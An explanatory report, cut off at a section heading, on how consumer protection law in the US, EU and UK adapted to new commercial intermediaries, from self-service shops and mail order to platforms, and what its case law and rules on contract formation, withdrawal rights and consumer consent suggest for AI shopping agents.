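# How consumer protection law adapted to new commercial intermediaries, and what that predicts for AI agents

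## Commercial intermediaries and the law that protects buyers

Consumer protection law governs dealings between businesses and the people who buy from them for private use. Its oldest rules were written for sales between two parties, a seller and a buyer who knows less about the goods. Most modern purchases also involve a commercial intermediary, which is a person, firm or system that stands between buyer and seller and shapes what the buyer sees, chooses or pays. New kinds of intermediary have repeatedly taken over tasks that buyers or sellers used to do, and courts, legislators and regulators have then had to decide whether the existing rules still fitted. AI systems that search, choose and pay on a person's behalf are the newest kind, and the main evidence about how the law will cope with them is how it dealt with the older kinds.

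### From the counter to the platform

A purchase involves at least four tasks: getting advice, inspecting the goods, selecting among them and paying. In a nineteenth-century shop, the goods sat behind a counter and a clerk handled most of these tasks. The clerk recommended goods, fetched them, weighed or measured them, then took the money or wrote the debt in a book. Buyers could ask the clerk questions, and because the clerk worked for the seller, a court could treat the answers as the seller's own.

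The mail-order catalogue, which Montgomery Ward began sending out from Chicago in 1872, offered a far wider selection than a village store. But buyers could not inspect the goods until after delivery, and had to rely on a printed description and a picture. They often paid in advance, so they bore the risk that nothing would arrive.

In self-service shops, of which the Piggly Wiggly grocery in Memphis (1916) is usually given as the first example, buyers could pick up the goods themselves, and the job of choosing fell to them. Clerks became cashiers, and manufacturers took over advising buyers through labels, brands and advertisements.

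A search engine stocks no goods and usually takes no money from buyers, but it narrows their choices because they rarely consider sellers far down the results. Its operator makes its money from advertisers who want to appear near the top. An online platform such as Amazon's marketplace or eBay also ranks offers, and it collects reviews from strangers in place of a clerk's advice, processes payments and sometimes stores and ships the goods. Often the platform doesn't own the goods and the formal seller is another firm, perhaps on another continent, so a buyer whose new charger catches fire may not know whom to blame.

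### Contract, tort and public enforcement

The earliest reported English cases about bad bargains date from the fifteenth century and concern such things as undelivered sacks of wool and casks of spoiled wine (Dickinson 2025, *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*). The traditional rule was *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware". Buyers had to inspect what they bought, but they could sue a seller who lied to them or went back on the deal.

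Those lawsuits survive as claims in contract and tort. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and a warranty is a promise about the goods that forms part of it. In the United States, a merchant who sells goods normally gives an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary use, and statutes in the EU and UK give consumers a similar guarantee that the seller cannot exclude. Buyers have to enforce these promises themselves, in court, and usually only against the other party to the contract. That limit matters a great deal when intermediaries are involved, because a search engine that leads someone to a crooked shop has made no promise about the shop's goods.

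Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract, such as fraud, negligence and the sale of dangerously defective products. It can hold a manufacturer liable to an injured person it never dealt with. But here too the victim has to sue, and few people sue over a forty-dollar product.

This is one of the reasons Dickinson gives for adding public enforcement. Another is that buyers often lack the information to protect themselves, and a third, which Dickinson calls more controversial, is that cognitive biases may stop them from looking after their own interests. In Dickinson's account, the seller's reputation and the threat of litigation still provide most of the deterrence, and government is a useful supplement. That is easier to accept for a high-street shop than for a platform seller who can escape a bad reputation by changing account names.

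In the United States the main public enforcer of this law is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914. Section 5 of the FTC Act originally banned only "unfair methods of competition", which protected business rivals more than customers. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled against the FTC in a case about a supposed obesity cure because the Commission had not shown that the advertising hurt any competitor. Congress closed this gap in *An Act To amend the Act creating the Federal Trade Commission* (1938), usually known as the Wheeler-Lea Act, which added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the ban. The same statute contains an early rule for intermediaries. It made some false advertising of food, drugs and cosmetics a crime, but exempted publishers, radio stations and advertising agencies from that penalty unless they refused to tell the FTC who had placed the advertisement.

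Under the current test, as summarised in an FTC memo on its powers (2025), a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The separate test for deception is based on a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, according to the legal reference text *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, so federal enforcement of the Act depends on what the Commission chooses to pursue. The Commission can bring a case before its own administrative judges or in federal court, but it needs a court to obtain civil penalties or refunds. The states have parallel statutes, most of which let buyers sue.

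The EU's general law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive selling, judged by its likely effect on an average consumer. Because it is a directive, member states must write its rules into national law, and national authorities and courts enforce them, some more vigorously than others. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which is not yet law. Britain kept its version of the UCPD rules after leaving the EU and has since moved them into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under that Act the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can itself fine a company up to 10% of global turnover, as the law firm Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes. The FTC cannot impose such fines on its own authority.

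### How the law adapts

Adaptation here means a change in law that responds to a new intermediary. It takes three forms, which differ in speed and force.

Sometimes a court or regulator reinterprets an old statute. The wording stays the same, but the doctrine, meaning the tests that courts and regulators apply, changes. Section 5 is well suited to this because Congress never defined "unfair or deceptive". The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* lists among the results a complaint against Facebook, which was brought under a power that Congress granted in the age of radio and led to a $5 billion civil penalty. Reinterpretation can reach conduct that is already under way, but a firm may learn what the rule is only when the enforcer sues, and a judge may reject the new reading.

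Legislators can also pass a new statute, or an agency can issue a binding rule under powers it already has. The FTC does this through trade regulation rules. Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, gives the Mail Order Merchandise Rule and the cooling-off period for door-to-door sales as examples. Breaking such a rule is treated like breaking a federal statute, and companies that do so knowingly owe civil penalties for each violation. The procedure is deliberately slow. The FTC must have reason to believe that a practice is "prevalent" before it starts, and it must hold informal hearings with limited cross-examination. An agency under these constraints can't make a rule about a new intermediary until the problems it causes are already widespread.

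Guidance, in which an enforcer publishes its view of what existing law requires, is the quickest and weakest form. A business does not break the law merely by departing from guidance, but it then knows what the enforcer will argue. On 9 March 2026, the CMA told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. The same day, it stated in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. In effect, the CMA was using guidance to announce a rereading of existing law.

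Whether rereading existing law will be enough depends on how new the problem is. Dickinson argues that online deception is in an important sense nothing new, but has become more efficient, since deceiving one more person now costs a scammer little more than one more targeted advertisement. If only efficiency has changed, old rules with more enforcement should mostly do. The CMA is less certain, holding that the law already applies but that AI agents raise new questions about whether the current tools are fit for purpose. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Dickinson is writing about dishonest sellers, whom courts have handled for five centuries, while much of the CMA's worry concerns a system that acts for the buyer and may not serve the buyer well.

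### What an AI agent is

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal, such as finding and buying a product, with limited supervision. The CMA describes agents as combining some autonomy, pursuit of an outcome rather than a single task, reasoning over several steps, and the ability to act across different services. The word "agent" causes confusion because in law an agent is someone with authority to commit another person, and calling software an agent does not settle whether it has that authority.

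It also matters whether the system recommends or buys. A chatbot that suggests three laptops leaves the decision and the checkout to the person, much as a magazine review does. A system that picks one laptop, fills in the delivery address and pays goes further than clerks, catalogues, search engines and platforms, which influenced the choice but generally left the buyer to make it. Human brokers and personal shoppers have long bought things for clients, but most people never shopped that way. Published figures often blur the line between recommending and buying, but Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that screens online orders for fraud, separates visits that come through a link from an AI assistant, sales in which AI played some part, and orders that an agent itself placed. Only the last category measures buying by software.

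An AI agent can act for the buyer or the seller. Consumers use a buyer's agent, such as Meta's Muse, introduced in September 2026, to make purchases. Businesses use a seller's agent, such as Walmart's Sparky or Home Depot's Magic Apron, to sell or to serve customers. The CMA lists answering customer queries, processing refunds and recommending products among the uses of sellers' agents. A seller's agent is in many ways like a counter clerk, and the CMA's statement about responsibility fits it fairly well. The statement is less useful to a consumer whose own agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop.

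Real products do not always fit into one category. Customers of the retailer Target can describe an occasion inside ChatGPT and buy the suggested products in one checkout, so the retailer is selling through an assistant that shoppers think of as their own. Meta's Muse is free to use, and Meta hopes to cover its running costs with transaction fees on the purchases Muse makes, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*.

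### Agentic shopping in late 2026

In March 2026 the CMA described consumer shopping agents as early products that searched, compared and took simple actions once the user confirmed. On 2 July Visa (2026) announced that AI agents were completing live purchases for cardholders at participating merchants in Europe. On 13 November OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for its agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States.

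*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that, for now, the user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses the card and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI thinks users will eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, product category or time. Much of the law on consent and authority will apply differently to a purchase the user approved with a fingerprint than to one an agent made within a budget the user set a month earlier.

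AI shopping agents performed unevenly when Visa tested 22 of them in autumn 2026, sending each on 15 trips to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Consumers seem to suspect these limits. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

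Purchases by AI agents appear to be growing fast but still make up a small share of sales. Forter counted 197 times as many agent-placed orders on its network in the days around Black Friday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Over the same weekend, the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents, Landymore writes, citing the *New York Times*, against $40 billion in total payments during the 2025 event. If Stripe's total held roughly steady, agents accounted for about one dollar in two thousand. The Forter and Stripe figures can both be right if agents placed almost no orders in 2025, and Stripe's are the better guide to how much of the market currently raises new legal questions. Stripe's head of economic research called agent purchasing a three-month-old technology and said that the people who use it seem to come back.

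AI that recommends is already a much larger business. Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's own assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business. So most of the money in 2025 was in seller's agents, which existing doctrine handles most easily.

Agents that buy check out in one of two ways. Some use a commerce protocol, a standard channel through which the shop hands its checkout to the software. Others use the shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, clicking and filling in forms. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through ordinary pages, up from 15% in early September, and Muse alone placed over half of all agent orders. Steele notes that some retailers ban AI agents from their sites. A shop may not know that a customer using its pages is software.

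## When a purchase becomes binding, and when it can be undone

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal that its maker is ready to stand by, and an acceptance is agreement to the terms proposed. Both parties can walk away until the offer is accepted, but after that neither can drop the deal without owing the other something. Many things that look like offers are only invitations to bargain, which English lawyers call "invitations to treat". An advertisement for a used car is usually one of these, since the owner has one car and may hear from ten buyers.

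In counter shops, the exact moment of agreement rarely mattered because the customer asked for a bottle of tonic, the clerk handed it over and the customer paid, all within a minute or so. Self-service spread those steps out. A shopper might carry the bottle around for a quarter of an hour before an employee looked at it, and it was unclear whether the shopper had already bought it.

### The shelf and the cash desk

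In March 1951 Boots, a chain of chemists, converted its shop in Edgware to self-service. Customers picked goods from the shelves and paid at one of two desks by the exit, where a registered pharmacist was on duty. Some of the medicines contained small amounts of substances on the official Poisons List, and a 1933 Act required a pharmacist to make or supervise the sale of these medicines. The Pharmaceutical Society, which had a legal duty to enforce the Act, argued that the sale took place at the shelf. It said the display was an offer that the customer accepted by putting the bottle in the basket, so the pharmacist at the desk could no longer refuse the sale.

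In *Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain v Boots Cash Chemists (Southern) Ltd* (1953), the England and Wales Court of Appeal held that the customer in a self-service shop makes an offer at the cash desk, and the shop accepts it there. The judges rejected the argument that the purchase became binding when goods went into the basket, mainly because a customer who then found a better product on the next shelf could not put the first one back without paying for it. Lord Justice Romer added that self-service shops would be much less popular if the public knew of such a rule. Lord Justice Somervell compared the shop to a bookseller's, where customers had always browsed freely and then taken their choice to an assistant.

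The ruling also suited shops, because if displaying goods counted as offering them, a shop could not refuse a sale. But the decision was narrower than its later fame suggests. The case involved no consumer complaint, and the Lord Chief Justice, whose earlier judgment the court upheld, had said that the pharmacist supervised the sale whenever the contract was formed, so Boots would have won anyway.

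The same analysis soon caused trouble in criminal law. In 1959 Parliament made it an offence to sell a flick knife or offer one for sale. A policeman in Bristol then saw one in a shop window with a ticket reading "Ejector knife, 4s.", and told the shopkeeper he would be reported for offering it for sale. The shopkeeper replied "Fair enough", according to the MP Barnett Janner's account to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1960). The Lord Chief Justice said he had at first thought it nonsense to deny that this was an offer. But the court assumed that Parliament knew what "offer" meant in contract law, and Parliament had often added "exposing for sale" when it wanted a statute to cover window displays. The shopkeeper had therefore committed no offence. ICLR's law-report entry for *Fisher v Bell* (1960) gives the principle that a court has no power to fill gaps in a statute.

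Janner asked leave to bring in a correcting bill on 6 December 1960, less than four weeks after the judgment. Case Judgments' *Fisher v Bell* reports that the Act that followed in 1961 added anyone who "exposes or has in possession for the purpose of sale or hire" such a knife. The law was corrected very quickly, partly because the court had more or less supplied the missing words and nobody influential was defending flick knives. The original mistake was easy to make because judges had worked out the meaning of "offer" to decide who owed what to whom, and Parliament then used the word for a different purpose. Janner noticed that the drafters of a weights and measures bill then before the House of Lords had left out the same words.

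### The bottle that explodes before the checkout

A contract for sale carries an implied warranty that the goods are fit for ordinary use. A shopper who can rely on that warranty does not have to prove that anybody was careless. So if a bottle of fizzy drink explodes between the shelf and the till, the shopper's compensation may depend on whether a contract already existed.

In *Lasky v. Economy Grocery Stores* (1946), Mary Lasky had put some bottles of tonic in her basket and was taking another from its case when it exploded and severely injured her. A jury found for her on the warranty, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court overturned the verdict. It accepted that the store had made an offer by displaying priced goods, which the English judges in Boots would later deny, but held that a shopper could accept only by bringing the goods to the cashier. Until then Lasky was free to put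 things back, as she testified she sometimes did, and the store could not make her pay. There was therefore no contract, and without a contract there was no warranty. Lasky lost because of the same freedom to put things back that Boots treated as a benefit to shoppers.

On 23 October 1970, Nathan Seigel took a six-pack of Coca-Cola from a display at a Giant Food supermarket in Maryland. He had walked three or four steps towards a cart when one or more of the bottles exploded, and he slipped, fell and was hurt. The trial court threw out his claims, but in *Sheeskin v. Giant Food, Inc* (1974) the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland sent the case against the store back for a jury to decide.

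On the warranty, the court reasoned that by displaying a six-pack with the price stamped on it, the store offered to transfer ownership to a customer who brought it to the checkout and paid. The store had not specified how a customer must accept, and in that case the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales statute that Maryland had enacted, allows any reasonable manner of acceptance. Taking the carton off the shelf with the intention of buying it was a reasonable way of promising to pay. The store's habit of letting people change their minds meant only that both sides had agreed to let them cancel the contract without penalty, not that there was no contract.

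Maryland's highest court agreed in *Giant Food, Inc. v. Washington Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1975). Giant had complained that this needlessly complicated the law of self-service. The court answered that the store itself had set the procedure. A customer who wanted a drink had to pick it up and carry it, so picking it up was the only reasonable way to accept the offer.

Both Maryland courts attributed the difference from Lasky to the Code, which came later and dropped the older focus on when ownership passes. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the Code permitted the Maryland result without requiring it, and lawyers have traditionally doubted whether a promise that one side can drop at any moment for no reason counts as a promise at all. But the Maryland courts' reading put the risk on the firm that had stacked the bottles, and courts elsewhere also favored that outcome.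 Miller (1977), in *Implied Warranty Protects Self-Service Shopper Even Before She Pays Retailer for Goods*, describes a Georgia case in which the bottle exploded as the customer was lifting the carton from her cart to the checkout counter, and the court also found a warranty.

Seigel's claim against the bottling company failed because there was no evidence that the bottles were defective when they left the company's control. The company had produced 288 million bottles in three years and received eleven complaints of explosions. Strict liability for defective products has since made it less important in injury cases when the contract was formed.

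### Buying at the door and by post

The Maryland judges had to stretch ordinary doctrine to give a buyer a contract and the right to cancel it without penalty. Regulators had already started creating cancellation rights directly for purchases made outside shops.

Someone who buys from a salesman at the door has not chosen to go shopping, and may find it hard to make the salesman leave. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972, it cited tricks for getting inside the door, high-pressure selling, false claims about the goods, high prices for poor merchandise and the nuisance of the visit itself. The rule gives the buyer three business days to cancel. The seller must explain this right aloud and in writing, and supply two copies of a cancellation form. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) kept the original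 $25 minimum purchase for sales in the home but raised it to $130 for sales in places such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, where the agency had less evidence of bad practices. One aim was to spare souvenir and farmers' market vendors the paperwork.

The rule does not apply to sales made entirely by mail or telephone or, as the FTC interprets it, over the internet. This makes sense if the problem is pressure, because a buyer can easily ignore a catalogue. Apart from false descriptions, which the law on deception covers, a mail-order buyer's problems start after payment. The FTC's notice *Mail or Telephone Order Merchandise* traces the Mail Order Rule of 1975 to complaints that sellers did not ship goods, shipped them late or were slow to give refunds. Under the Mail Order Rule, a seller may solicit orders only if it has a reasonable basis for expecting to ship within the time it states, or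 within 30 days if it states none. A seller that is going to be late must ask the buyer to agree to the delay and promptly refund the money if the buyer does not.

The FTC relied on its Section 5 power over both deceptive and unfair practices. It reasoned that a shipping date implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a date without grounds is deceptive. A seller that delays without notice unilaterally changes the contract, which is unfair because the buyer loses the chance to cancel and get the goods sooner elsewhere.

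The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) extended the Mail Order Rule to telephone orders in 1993. This also covered internet orders, since people then reached the internet through a telephone line, but the coverage became doubtful once cable connections took over. The *Mail or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule* (2014) removed the doubt by naming all internet orders, including those made through apps, seven years after the FTC had first asked for comments on the point. The FTC argued that buyers do not expect their protection to depend on how they connect, and that sellers cannot tell how a buyer is connected. Both arguments would also apply to orders placed by an AI agent, and the wording looks broad enough to cover them. But the rule protects buyers only against sellers who fail to deliver. It gives no right to return goods that arrive on time but disappoint the buyer.

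European law does give that right. It also started with doorstep sales, when a 1985 directive gave consumers at least seven days to cancel a contract made during a trader's uninvited visit. The Distance Selling Directive of 1997 extended cancellation to purchases by post, telephone and other remote means, which US federal law never did, and set a minimum of seven working days. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 merged the two regimes and set a single period of 14 days, which for goods runs from delivery. Its preamble still justifies the right separately for each kind of sale, because doorstep buyers may face surprise or psychological pressure, while distance buyers cannot see the goods before they buy.

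A consumer can withdraw without giving a reason. The trader refunds the price and the standard cost of delivery, and the consumer normally pays the return postage. The consumer must also compensate the trader for any loss of value caused by handling the goods more than a shopper could in a store. Purchases not covered by the right include made-to-measure goods, food that spoils quickly, hotel rooms for fixed dates and plane tickets.

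Many people who had this right found it awkward to use. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* describes consumers searching for forms, drafting emails and working through customer-support menus. A 2023 amending directive, mostly about financial services, therefore requires every trader that sells to consumers through an online interface to provide a withdrawal function. The aim, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *The online withdrawal button* (2026), is to make leaving a contract as easy as entering it. Under the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023), the function must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or an equally clear phrase, prominently displayed and available for the whole withdrawal period. Mondaq explains that a second step asks the consumer to confirm. The duty has applied since 19 June 2026,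 subject to each member state writing it into national law.

The withdrawal function arrived just as some consumers stopped using shops' websites themselves. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) points out that an AI agent that buys through a commerce protocol never encounters a button, so the trader cannot comply in the way the drafters imagined. Busch suggests considering a "withdrawal API" alongside the button, which would let software cancel the order. This is not yet pressing for most orders, since agents still mostly buy through shops' ordinary web pages. But even then, a consumer who bought through an assistant may never have opened the shop's site, and may have to work out which shop's button to look for.

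### What returns cost

Whether a right to return goods is worth its cost depends mostly on how often buyers guess wrong. Suppose a shop can supply a jacket for €50, and the jacket is worth €90 to a certain buyer if it fits and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of a fit is one in two and the shop allows no returns, the jacket is worth €45 on average, and a sensible buyer won't order it. Now suppose the buyer can send it back, at a total cost of €12 in postage, inspection and lost resale value. The average order gains €20 from the chance that the jacket fits and loses €6 from the chance that it doesn't, so the right to return makes possible a purchase with an average net gain of €14. But if the chance of a fit is only one in five, the average order gains €8 and loses €9.60, and it would be better not to place it.

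A buyer who can return things for free will order even when unsure. Shops recover the cost of returns through their prices, so customers who keep what they order pay for those who order three sizes and send back two. The EU rule on return postage shifts part of that cost to the buyer who returns the goods. Retailers may waive the postage, and many large ones do so to attract customers.

Critics of compulsory withdrawal rights can argue that the market makes them unnecessary, since shops that want customers will offer returns and the others can charge less. US federal law takes roughly this position on mail order. The argument is weakest for door-to-door sales. The Direct Selling Association, the sellers' trade body, asked the FTC to let companies substitute their own return policies, which it said were often more generous than the rule. The FTC refused, reasoning that without a federal minimum,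 sellers could pressure buyers into bargaining away their right to cancel. People shopping on a web page don't face that kind of pressure, so the case for a compulsory right in distance sales rests on the buyer's inability to inspect the goods. That case is strong when the shop is unknown and could vanish next month, but weak when the buyer is ordering a fourth pair of the same running shoes.

AI agents make the inspection argument stronger, because the consumer may have seen neither the goods nor the offer. A right to cancel without giving a reason also avoids disputes over whether the person or the software made the mistake. But if real orders went wrong nearly as often as the trips in Visa's test of shopping agents, shops that had done nothing wrong would pay much of the cost, and the firms that built the agents would pay nothing unless the shops had negotiated a contribution. Flights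 and fixed-date hotel rooms, which are obvious tasks to give an agent, would remain outside the right.

### Contracts with machines

At the Boots cash desk, a person could still refuse a sale. The English judges in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971) dealt with an automatic barrier, which could not refuse a customer. Francis Thornton drove up to a car park in London, a light turned from red to green, and a machine issued a ticket. The ticket referred to conditions posted inside, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was badly hurt when he came back for his car, partly through the company's fault.

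Lord Denning reasoned that the company made the offer by holding its machine out as ready for customers, and that the motorist accepted by driving in. A customer cannot bargain with a ticket machine or get it to take the ticket back, so conditions that appear on the ticket come too late to be part of the contract. The other two judges were more cautious and relied on the company's failure to draw enough attention to such an unusual condition. If Denning was right, the offer comes from the seller rather than the customer when a machine replaces the cashier. In both settings, though, the contract arises when the customer loses the practical chance to back out.

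Online shops also sell by machine, but many restore the Boots position through their terms. These treat the customer's order as an offer, which the shop accepts only when it dispatches the goods. Before then, the shop can cancel orders placed at a mistaken price.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that a person uses to initiate an action or respond to one, in whole or in part without review by an individual. Section 14 lets two such programs form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. The definition depends on the absence of human review and names no particular technology, so it fits AI agents without amendment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that shopping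 agents can probably bind the people who use them. English law has no equivalent of Section 14. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, contracts that AI agents make there will have to rely on the ordinary rules of agency and will bind only within the agent's authority.

UETA also lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error when dealing with another person's electronic agent and the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must give prompt notice, try to return the goods and not have used them. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no review page could use this right if they met these conditions, and the seller's terms cannot remove it. The Future of Privacy Forum reads this as letting users undo a shopping agent's purchase if they had no chance to correct the mistake. It adds that developers have a reason to include confirmation prompts and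 purchase limits, since these make the resulting contracts harder to undo.

The statute's wording protects the buyer less than that reading does. It concerns an error the individual makes in dealing with someone else's software. Suppose a consumer's own agent misunderstands an instruction and orders the wrong printer from a shop with an adequate order-review page. The consumer has made no error in dealing with the shop, and the shop provided a chance to correct one. A court could perhaps treat the AI company's program as the "other person's" agent, but it would then be undoing the shop's sale because of the AI company's mistake.

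Without a statute, a party who wants to escape a mistaken bargain generally has to show that the other side knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how this rule applies when programs make the trades on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped the exchange from generating its usual prices. Quoine's system began closing out some customers' positions, and the only prices available were emergency ones that B2C2's programmer had written into the algorithm, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

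The majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed from writing the program up to the time of the trades. The programmer had included the emergency price as a precaution and had no plan to profit from somebody's error, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he would have let Quoine undo them.

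The majority's test works because a program like B2C2's does only what its programmer specified, whereas a language model's developers do not know what it will buy. Suppose an AI agent buys a €1,500 laptop that a shop has listed by accident at €15. The consumer may be asleep, and the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the shop. Under the majority's test, it is hard to find anyone who knew of the mistake, so the shop would have to sell the laptop for €15 unless its terms had delayed acceptance until dispatch. Lord Mance's question still has an obvious answer. It seems the better test for AI agents, though it comes from a dissent in a dispute between professional traders.

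### Who presses the order button

In the EU, the main rule on consent at an automated checkout is Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, which legislators aimed at websites that looked free but later billed their users. When a consumer orders online, the trader must make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If there is a button, it must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something just as clear. If the trader does not comply, the contract does not bind the consumer.

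The EU's Court of Justice applies the rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a hotel tried to charge a guest who had clicked "complete booking" and never turned up. The court held that only the words on the button count, however clearly the rest of the booking process had shown the price.

It is unsettled whether an AI agent can give the acknowledgement for a consumer. Busch ranks this among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law. Before the Commission published its DFA proposal, Busch urged it to use the DFA to close the most serious gaps.

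The argument for allowing it is that the button exists to stop people from taking on a debt without realising it, and a person who has told software to buy a kettle for under €40 knows they will be spending money. People have always been able to send someone else to the shop, and the purchase is generally accepted as valid even though they did not see the till.

However, the text requires the consumer's own acknowledgement at the time of the order. An instruction given three weeks earlier may not make the consumer aware of a particular debt to a particular seller. The strict ruling in *Fuhrmann-2* also makes it harder for a shop to rely on anything that happened outside its own checkout, including what the consumer told the agent.

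Shops have more at stake than buyers. If an agent's click does not count, a consumer who regrets the agent's purchase can say the contract never bound them, with no 14-day limit, even for a hotel room or a flight. Retailers often cannot tell that software is pressing the button, so even a careful one can do little to protect itself except try to keep agents out.

The difficulty is smaller, but remains, where a person approves each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet currently requires. The person acknowledges the payment on OpenAI's screen, but the legal duty belongs to the retailer. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's note on the equivalent UK rule, also places the duty on the retailer. It adds that a provider whose design prevents the retailer from complying may itself risk committing an unfair commercial practice. A retailer selling through an assistant therefore depends on another company's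 wording to comply. A fingerprint scan may show that the payment was authorized without showing that the wording met the rule.

Busch would treat purchases differently depending on how much the person takes part. Where someone reviews and confirms each order, light disclosure rules may be enough. Where the agent buys alone within preset limits, Busch wants stricter rules on how the agent is built, possibly including compulsory "circuit-breakers" that require fresh human confirmation above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. A circuit-breaker would let an agent reorder washing powder but stop it before it booked a €2,000 holiday. Like the order button, it would do little for someone who taps "approve" without reading.

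## The average consumer

Someone who taps "approve" without reading may have been careless, or the screen may have misled them. A court cannot tell which without deciding how carefully buyers ought to read. Almost any commercial message will mislead somebody, so the law needs a benchmark, an imagined buyer, and treats a message as misleading if it would mislead that buyer.

EU law judges a label or advertisement by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts also allow for social, cultural and linguistic differences. US law uses the reasonable consumer, who acts reasonably in the circumstances. Under either test, a judge reads the label or advertisement as this buyer would and considers whether it would probably mislead them in a way that matters to the purchase. Both tests are fairly recent, and each replaced an approach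 that also took into account the mistakes of gullible or hurried buyers. Dickinson nevertheless presents them as versions of one old bargain, under which sellers must be honest and buyers must look out for themselves.

The choice of benchmark can decide a case by itself. In the early 1990s Mars sold ice-cream bars that were 10% bigger than usual, in wrappers with a coloured strip marked "+10%". The strip covered well over 10% of the wrapper. A German association that polices unfair trading sued, arguing that shoppers would take the size of the strip for the size of the increase. The Court of Justice held in 1995 that reasonably circumspect consumers know the two are not necessarily linked. A shopper who only glanced into the freezer might well have made the mistake, and Mars would probably have lost if the benchmark had been based on that shopper.

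### From the credulous buyer to the reasonable one

In the 1930s, salesmen for the Standard Education Society told householders that they had been specially selected to receive a free encyclopedia and would pay only for a loose-leaf service that kept it up to date. In fact, the price of $69.50 was what everyone paid for the books and the service together. The FTC ordered the company to stop. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, struck out that part of the order because he could not take seriously the idea that a buyer would be foolish enough to believe the books were free.

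The Supreme Court restored the FTC's order in *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937). Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a statement can be obviously false to experienced people and still deceive others, and wrote that "laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious". Protecting trusting buyers was easy to justify in this case because the salesmen were lying and their false claims served no legitimate purpose.

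Exaggerated claims were harder to judge. Charles of the Ritz sold a face cream under the name "Rejuvenescence", and the FTC decided that the name was a promise to restore youth. The company replied that no straight-thinking person could believe that. In 1944 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the FTC, holding that the law also protects "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC did not have to produce a customer who had been fooled. That year the court also let the FTC stop the makers of a Clairol dye from claiming that it colored hair permanently, on the theory that a buyer might expect it to color hair that had not grown yet.

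If one person's misunderstanding were enough to make a claim deceptive, sellers would have to give up statements that are true and useful to nearly everyone. The FTC recognized this in 1963, in a case about a swimming aid worn under a bathing suit and advertised as "invisible". The agency said that a few misguided souls may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that bakers elsewhere could still use the name.

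The general change came in October 1983, when the FTC's chairman, James Miller, sent Congress a policy statement on deception. From then on, the Commission would judge a practice by its likely effect on the reasonable consumer, though Congress had not amended Section 5. Miller was an economist appointed by President Reagan, and the change came more from concern about overregulation than from any new way of selling. Two of the five commissioners objected, partly because they worried that it would leave gullible buyers less protected.

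How much protection buyers lost is less clear than the change in wording suggests. Under the 1983 statement, a reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it, and misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. When a seller targets a particular audience, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that audience. The statement's examples include terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated cure claims, and doctors, who know more than the public about prescription drugs. The encyclopedia salesmen would almost certainly still lose, because reasonable people believe plausible lies told to them at home. The Clairol order would probably not survive. A federal appeals court in California said in 1986 that the new standard required the FTC to prove more than the old one had.

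### The fleeting shopper and the six-grain egg

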